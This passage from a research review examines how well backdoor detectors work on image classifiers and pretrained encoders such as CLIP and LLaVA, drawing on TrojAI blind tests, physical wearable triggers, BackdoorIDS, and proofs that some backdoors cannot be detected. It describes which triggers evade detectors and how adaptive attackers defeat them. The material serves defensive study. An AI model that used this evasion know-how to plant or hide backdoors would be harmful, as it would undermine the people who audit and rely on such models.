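
Overlap may therefore increase both errors by creating small patterns in clean models and making the features of attacked and normal images harder to separate.

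### Earlier failures with adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples had already found that good results on digits often do not carry over to photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods, starting with attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

One detection method used principal component analysis, which describes images by the directions in which they vary, ordered from most variation to least. On MNIST, adversarial examples differed clearly from clean digits in the last directions. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the way MNIST places each digit in the middle of a larger black frame, which leaves the border pixels almost always zero. The last 74 of the 784 directions consist mainly of these pixels and hardly vary among clean digits, so the detector could pick up the attack's slight changes to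 the border. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the method found no difference between clean and adversarial images on that dataset.

Backdoors may be easier to detect on MNIST because the usual trigger sits in a corner, where pixels are nearly always black in clean images. Finding that trigger is weak evidence that a method can find a similar mark in a photograph.

A second method, kernel density estimation, checks whether an image's late-layer features lie close to those of training images with the same label. It detected adversarial examples on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more normal than the original photographs.

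Not every method did worse on photographs. One method, which switches off random neurons and measures how much the output varies, caught 75% of the attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Another, which uses features from the hidden layers, did poorly on both datasets, catching 62% with a false-positive rate of 37% on MNIST and 56% with a rate of 40% on CIFAR-10.

*A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (Kumar, 2018) describes a detector that uses only an image's pixels. It treats the image as a matrix and splits it into simple patterns of decreasing strength. The weakest patterns contribute little to clean images, and an adversarial change makes them stronger. The detector sums the squared strengths of these weak patterns and flags an image if the total falls outside the range that covers the middle 90% of clean training images. The false-positive rate is therefore about 10%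 on any dataset.

At this rate, the detector caught every adversarial image on MNIST and between 78% and 90% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack and its strength. The upper limit of the normal range was about three times as high for CIFAR-10 as for MNIST. This fits the idea that a small change stands out less in photographs because clean ones already contain fine detail. Kumar used a different classifier for each dataset, but the detector never runs the classifier, so this could affect the result only by producing different attacks. The idea fits less well with the detector catching fewer of the strongest changes than of the weakest on CIFAR-10, since stronger changes should add more to the weak patterns.

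Attacks on MNIST also tend to need larger changes to the image than attacks on CIFAR-10, and larger changes are easier to detect. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) explains, drawing on earlier work, that MNIST digits are so uniform that a network becomes very certain about them, so an attacker must make a larger change to fool it. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the changes that fooled an unprotected network had an average length of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.17 on one CIFAR-10 network.

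This explanation applies to backdoors only indirectly. A backdoor attacker trains the network to respond to the trigger, so the trigger does not have to overcome the network's certainty. But Neural Cleanse compares the planted trigger with the smallest patterns that work for clean classes. If those patterns are large on MNIST, a planted trigger can be fairly large and still stand out as smaller.

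The limits of Neural Cleanse only partly fit the pattern that colour natural images are harder. It could detect triggers covering a larger share of the image on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but the largest share it could detect was on YouTube Face, which consists of photographs.

### Does colour itself matter?

Colour datasets differ from MNIST in image size and content, and often in the number of classes. Researchers also usually train larger networks on them. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (2018), the CIFAR-10 network had over ten times as many trainable parameters as the MNIST network. TrojAI tests of detectors that analyse a model's weights showed that network size alone can affect detection.

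Some results suggest that colour is neither necessary nor sufficient to make detection hard. CBD caught every backdoor in its main test on SVHN, a dataset of colour photographs of digits. At its higher threshold, one masking defence did slightly worse on the grey images of Fashion-MNIST than on the colour images of CIFAR-10.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains* (Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) compared attacks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST under unusually similar conditions. Both datasets have ten classes, and the study used the same two network designs and 50,000 training images for each. Attacks that changed labels always succeeded on both datasets with at least 300 poisoned images. Clean-label attacks worked much better on CIFAR-10. Koffas and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10's three colour channels, which let the trigger carry more information.

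Koffas's group did not test this explanation with grey copies of CIFAR-10, and their results suggest another one. Both networks had about 94% clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 85% and 90% on CIFAR-10. A network that easily recognises the clothes is less likely to learn the trigger, as the group says of Fashion-MNIST. Turner and colleagues had already shown that clean-label attacks work better when the poisoned images are harder to recognise. Colour does not guarantee success either, since Yang's group could not get Turner's attack to work on Tiny ImageNet, even at high poisoning rates.

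The closest experiment comparing grey and colour versions of the same images measured how easily adversarial examples mislead a network, not how easily a defender can detect them. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks that converted every image to grey before classifying it, which lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.2% to 88.3%. Under an attack that shifts the colours of the whole image, an ordinary network's accuracy was 3.0% in colour and 4.1% in grey. Networks trained to resist this attack scored 45.8% in colour and 38.9% in grey. Removing colour therefore gave the ordinary network almost no protection and made the resistant one weaker.

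No published study seems to have compared a backdoor detector on grey and colour copies of the same images. Converting only the test images to grey would not be enough for this comparison, because a network trained in colour may classify grey images badly. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021), this conversion lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.7% to 86.3%, but most of the ImageNet networks tested in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) lost very little accuracy on grey images.

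For a fair experiment, researchers would train new models on colour and grey versions of CIFAR-10. The grey version would repeat the brightness value in all three channels so that both could use the same network design. Both versions would have the same poisoned images and a black-and-white trigger, and the researchers would check that the attack succeeds equally often. They would also need a third group of models, trained on fewer colour images so that their clean accuracy matches that of the grey models. Without this group, they could not separate the effect of losing colour from the effect of lower accuracy.

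The search would also need two versions, one that allows coloured patterns and one that allows only grey ones. Neural Cleanse could search for coloured patterns even in a model trained on grey images, which never contain them. Comparing the two versions would show whether allowing colour in the search causes errors.

Comparing false-positive rates also requires enough clean models. With 200 in each group, a true difference between rates of 5% and 15% would be statistically significant about nine times in ten. Many published comparisons use 10 to 50 clean models per dataset, too few to detect such a difference reliably.

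A second experiment could test the effect of colour by tinting each MNIST digit and its background at random, regardless of class. If detection stayed as easy as on ordinary MNIST, colour alone would be unlikely to explain why colour natural images are harder.

### When simple images are harder

STRIP and SCALE-UP flag an image if its label stays the same when the image is disturbed, so they need the labels of clean images to change easily. Photographs with overlapping classes can suit these methods, because a small disturbance may be enough to change the label. The labels of clean digits can be too stable, as STRIP's tests on MNIST suggest.

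SCALE-UP should work particularly poorly on MNIST, because it cuts off brightened pixel values at 1 and most pixels in a digit are already close to 0 or 1. Brightening therefore changes little except the grey edges of the strokes, which makes the digit slightly thicker. A clean digit should keep its label in all five brightened copies and get the highest possible score, just like a triggered one. SCALE-UP would then flag clean digits, or miss attacks if the defender set the threshold high enough to avoid these false alarms.

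Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP can fail on simple tasks such as MNIST and GTSRB, but they suggest a different reason. They suspect the images in these datasets are so simple and uniform that the network overfits the clean images as well as the triggered ones, so both keep their labels when brightened.

Both explanations could apply to MNIST. The limit on pixel values explains less about GTSRB, because its photographs of traffic signs contain many intermediate values. However, some photographs are dark, and brightening them could make the signs easier to read.

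An experiment on MNIST could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could redraw the digits with a value of 0.3 on a background of 0.1 and train new networks on them. The digits would be just as uniform, but multiplying by 5 would reduce their contrast with the background, and multiplying by 11 would turn the whole image white. If multiplication then changed the predicted labels of clean digits and SCALE-UP began to work, the limit on pixel values would be the main cause. Overfitting would be the better explanation if the labels stayed the same in most of the copies where the digit is still visible.

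## Do the reported rates hold outside the benchmarks?

The reported rates often do not hold outside the benchmarks. Most detectors do worse on models, triggers and networks that differ from the ones their designers used. In the largest blind test, though, the best detectors distinguished most backdoored image classifiers from clean ones.

### A test on hidden models

Researchers who design a detector usually also train the models it is tested on, so they can keep adjusting the detector until it does well on them. The TrojAI programme prevented this by keeping its test models secret. Each team sent its detector as a self-contained program to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran it without an internet connection and published the score. Reese and colleagues explain that giving teams the test models would have let them examine the models by hand, whereas the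 programme wanted automatic detection.

Each round had a public training set of models labelled as backdoored or clean, a hidden test set, and a second hidden set called the *holdout*. Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours, so they could have tuned it to the test set by trial and error. The organisers could check for this with the holdout set. The programme, which also covered text and malware, produced 19,264 models in total, about half of them with backdoors.

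NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the documentation for round 1, describes 1,000 training models and 100 test models that sorted invented traffic signs into five classes. A program pasted each sign onto a road scene and varied the weather, viewing angle, size and position. Half the models had a backdoor triggered by a single-colour polygon on the sign. Because of a software bug, two of the test models that NIST had labelled as backdoored contained no trigger, so a detector that correctly classified them as clean would have been marked wrong.

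Because the images were synthetic, the organisers could control exactly when a trigger worked. Class-conditional triggers worked only on signs of one class, while others worked only in a certain place, such as the bottom left of the sign, or only in a certain colour. The organisers often added triggers that did not meet these conditions to correctly labelled training images, so that the model would learn the condition as well as the mark. A model could have up to four triggers, and some triggers were photo filters that changed the whole image.

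The table gives AUROC values for the teams that used trigger inversion, which Reese's group call arguably the programme's most successful approach. A dash means Reese's group list only one team.

| Image round | Best AUROC | Lowest AUROC listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2020) | 0.91 | – |
| 2 (August 2020) | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 3 (December 2020) | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 4 (February 2021) | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 11 (September 2022) | 0.86 | – |

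Another submission in round 11 reached 0.966, so the 0.86 does not mean that detection had become worse overall. These scores are good but lower than the near-perfect ones many designers report on their own models. Scores also varied widely between teams in the same round, although all of them used the same general approach.

Some leaderboard scores improved with little improvement in detection. The main score was at first cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers, so teams learned to make their detectors' outputs less confident. In round 11, one team lowered its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 while its AUROC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966.

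### Overfitting and sensitive settings

Reese and colleagues compared how the round 4 detectors did on the training, test and holdout models. Many did better on the training models, which is a sign of overfitting. Three early submissions from the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the round's target. Results were not clearly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions had probably not inflated the published scores much.

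The organisers also ran detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two rounds. Although these rounds were similar, several strong detectors did poorly outside their own round. One team's round 4 detectors did well on round 4 but not on rounds 2 and 3. Some Perspecta-PurdueRutgers detectors did well on rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably well on round 3, so good results can carry over, at least between similar collections of models.

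A detector's accuracy also depends on its settings. NIST's analysts retrained two leading detectors many times, changing one setting at a time within the range its designers suggested. Both detectors were built for models that locate objects in pictures, so the exact figures may not apply to classifiers. For each setting, the analysts tried 128 values and tested each resulting detector on 119 models, which gave 15,232 verdicts.

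One of these detectors, from the ICSI-2 team, uses many small decision trees to judge whether a model has a backdoor. When the analysts varied the minimum number of examples at the end of a branch, only 1% of verdicts were wrong. When they varied the number of features each tree could use, 21% were wrong, with false alarms on 27% of the clean models and misses on 14% of the backdoored ones. No range of learning rates was clearly safe, because right and wrong verdicts came from overlapping values. A published rate for a detector like this applies only to the settings its designers chose.

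The type of backdoor and the number of classes also affected accuracy. In an analysis of 96 successful round 11 submissions, detection accuracy on backdoored models was more than 20% lower when none of the triggers was a photo filter. Small polygons were therefore harder to detect than changes to the whole image, the opposite of what Neural Cleanse and STRIP would suggest. Accuracy was 76% for models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% for those with more. In round 4, however, one team seemed to do worse with few classes and another with many, so the effect of class count may depend on the detector.

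### What makes a backdoor detectable in theory?

According to a theory from Indiana University Bloomington in the TrojAI final report, a backdoor is harder to detect when the distance *d* between the task the developer wanted and the task the backdoored model learned is small. In the theory, each task is a probability distribution over images and labels, and *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

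Let P(B) be the probability that an ordinary image is one on which the trigger would work, and P(A) the probability of meeting such an image with the trigger already in it. Let β be the weight that the backdoored task gives to triggered images, relative to how common their clean originals are. If triggered images are at least as common in the backdoored task as in ordinary data, then

*d* ≤ βP(B) / (1 − P(A) + βP(B)).

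The two sides are equal if the backdoored task always gives triggered images labels that they never have in ordinary data.

Suppose the trigger never occurs in ordinary data, always produces a wrong label, and has a β of 0.1. If it works on every image, *d* is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.09. If it works on only one of ten equally common classes, *d* is 0.01 / 1.01, or about 0.01. This fits the difficulty many detectors have with source-specific backdoors. A trigger that still works after small changes is easier to detect, because it affects more images.

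The theory does not predict any particular detector's detection rate, and a defender usually knows neither distribution. Round 1 also gave the theory little support. NIST poisoned either about 10% or about 50% of the images in the target class, and the theory implies that the backdoor should be easier to detect at 50%. But NIST found no clear relationship between the difficulty of detection and the poisoned share, the trigger size or the choice between three architectures. Even 10% may have been enough to make the backdoor obvious. Detection can be much worse with far fewer poisoned images, as UNICORN's results on *BadNets* suggest.

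### Real objects as triggers

In most benchmarks, a program pastes the trigger into the image. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) tested triggers that people can wear. The researchers photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without each of seven triggers: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. This produced 3,205 photographs. They trained face-recognition models on data in which 25% of the images showed a trigger and were labelled as the target person.

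Six of the objects caused the VGG16 network to classify 98% to 100% of photographs as the target person. Earrings succeeded only 69% of the time, because the network relied mainly on the face. When Wenger's group digitally moved sunglasses off the face, the sunglasses' success rate fell from 99% to 81%.

The table shows how four detectors did on the six successful triggers. It gives the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse flagged, with ten models per trigger, and the share of triggered images that each of the other three detectors found.

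| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

STRIP's threshold allowed 5% false positives. Activation clustering flagged 58% to 74% of clean images and a smaller share of poisoned ones. Removing the images that spectral signatures flagged and retraining the model lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points.

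Wenger and colleagues think the detectors failed because real objects produce features much like those in clean photographs. They also found that when STRIP blends in a second picture, a worn object becomes less visible, so the label changes as it would for a clean image. Neural Cleanse is known to miss large triggers, which could explain its results for sunglasses and bandanas. Trigger size does not explain why it missed every tattoo, since the tattoos were about as small as the earrings.

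The results for activation clustering may have another cause. The training set had only about 43 clean photographs of each person but about 140 poisoned ones, all with the target person's label, so poisoned images made up roughly three quarters of the target class. Activation clustering tends to flag the wrong group when most of a class is poisoned. Spectral signatures probably had a similar problem, because so many poisoned images pull the class average close to them. Neural Cleanse and STRIP don't have this problem, so their low rates are better evidence that worn objects are hard to detect.

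Real-world conditions can also hinder the attacker. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) found that most existing backdoors are vulnerable to image transformations, but also describes a way to make them more robust. In the tests by Wenger's group, the sunglasses and the bandana still worked despite blurring, compression and noise.

### Vision transformers and pretrained encoders

Much of the evidence on detectors comes from convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. TrojAI's round 11 also included vision transformers. Detectors from the three teams whose accuracy varied most between architectures correctly classified 76% to 83% of the vision transformers, compared with 83% to 95% of the ResNet-50 models. But two of the three teams did even worse on MobileNet, a small convolutional network.

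Many developers now add a small classifier of their own to a *pretrained encoder*, a network that has learned from a very large collection of images to turn any picture into a list of features. A backdoor in the encoder can affect every classifier built on it. The encoder outputs no classes, so a defender can't use Neural Cleanse's method of looking for one class that stands out.

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for this situation that examines one incoming image at a time and needs no clean images.

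1. Divide the image into a 16 × 16 grid and cover the squares one by one, in random order, until three quarters are covered.
2. Record the encoder's features at every step.
3. Calculate the average distance between the first five sets of features and multiply it by a scaling factor to obtain a radius.
4. Group the feature sets using this radius. If they form more than one group, flag the image.

The features of a triggered image depend almost entirely on the trigger, so covering squares of the image hardly changes them at first, and the radius is tiny. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the features jump to those of the ordinary picture and form a second group. The features of a clean image change more gradually and usually stay in one group.

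The table lists the detection rate and then the false-positive rate for BackdoorIDS and two earlier methods. CLIP is an encoder trained on images and their captions, and LLaVA is a model that answers questions about images.

| Encoder and test images | BackdoorIDS | PatchProcessing | DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 95.8% / 17.4% | 84.3% / 22.7% | 89.0% / 18.5% |
| ResNet-34, GTSRB | 82.8% / 19.2% | 74.7% / 25.1% | 69.9% / 20.9% |
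| CLIP with ResNet-50, ImageNet | 93.1% / 28.4% | 63.1% / 31.8% | 70.2% / 25.3% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer, ImageNet | 95.8% / 25.8% | 83.0% / 26.8% | 55.1% / 28.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, everyday scenes | 97.0% / 23.8% | 41.0% / 27.5% | 7.0% / 29.7% |

BackdoorIDS's low detection rate on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs, is less serious than it looks, because only 49% of the triggered images it missed activated the backdoor. As a result, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time after detection.

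The false-positive rates are a bigger problem. With triggers in 5% of the images, as in these tests, only about 16% of the alarms for the CLIP vision transformer would be correct. Rejecting the flagged images lowered its clean accuracy on ImageNet from 61.4% to 46.9%. Huang and colleagues report that using more than five initial feature sets can bring false positives close to zero with a slight loss of detection, so their default settings may be a poor choice for a busy service.

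Ordinary image compression can also stop BackdoorIDS from working. When Huang's group saved the images for the CLIP vision transformer at a JPEG quality below 40 out of 100, it could no longer detect the triggered ones. Many photographs online have been compressed at least once, so a test on uncompressed images may overstate the detection rate.

### Clean-label attacks and attackers who know the detector

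CCA-UD found every poisoned training image in one clean-label attack, but BARBIE missed nearly every model with the *Checkerboard* backdoor. A high detection rate against one clean-label attack is therefore weak evidence of the rate against others.

An attacker who knows which detector a defender uses can often evade it. When designers tested their own detectors against such attackers, DFBScanner missed most backdoored models and SCALE-UP did no better than chance, while UniGuard still caught most triggered images. Designers have little incentive to look for the strongest attack on their own method, so a determined attacker might evade it more often than in these tests. Reese's group say that adaptive attacks easily break defences based on rules of thumb, and they recommend more methods with proven guarantees.

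### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient algorithm, however well designed, can tell some backdoored models from clean ones much better than by guessing. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

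The first result concerns defenders who can only submit images and see the outputs. It applies to any model and uses a *digital signature*, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor activates only when the input contains a valid signature, so a defender without the key can't activate it by testing.

The second result covers defenders with full access to the model, including its architecture, weights and training data. It applies to certain methods that learn from *random features*, where the developer draws part of the network at random and trains only the rest. A dishonest contractor can use the prescribed training algorithm and data but tamper with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly.

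If their assumptions hold, the two results rule out an efficient detector that catches every possible backdoor, but they do not show that all backdoors are undetectable. The first result also doesn't protect an attacker whose victim can inspect the model. Reese and colleagues point out that most models use well-known architectures, so a buyer can notice unexplained changes to the structure. The second result has not been proved for the fully trained convolutional networks and transformers that most detectors examine.

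The theorem is also compatible with the guarantee of CBD, the certified detector, because that guarantee covers only small triggers that withstand random noise. Changing any part of a digital signature normally makes it invalid, so a backdoor based on one would probably fall outside the guarantee.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this kind of secrecy is impossible for a common class of attacks. In these attacks, the rule that decides which inputs are triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. Since the training program must have learned the rule from those examples, a defender who has equally many, correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers, can run the same program and learn it too.

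The defender's copy has the same error rates as the attacker's backdoor. If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and activates by mistake on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the copy's total error is

ε₁P(trigger) + ε₀P(no trigger).

For example, if ε₁ is 2%, ε₀ is 1% and half the inputs are triggers, the copy is wrong 1.5% of the time. The attacker could not use labels to plant a rule that is too complex for the defender to learn this way.

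The proof applies to image classifiers as well as to the language models in Kaneko's experiments. It does not cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers or optimise the poisoned images themselves, as some clean-label attacks do. It also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights does not by itself provide representative examples of triggers, and a customer who has just downloaded a suspect model normally has no such examples.
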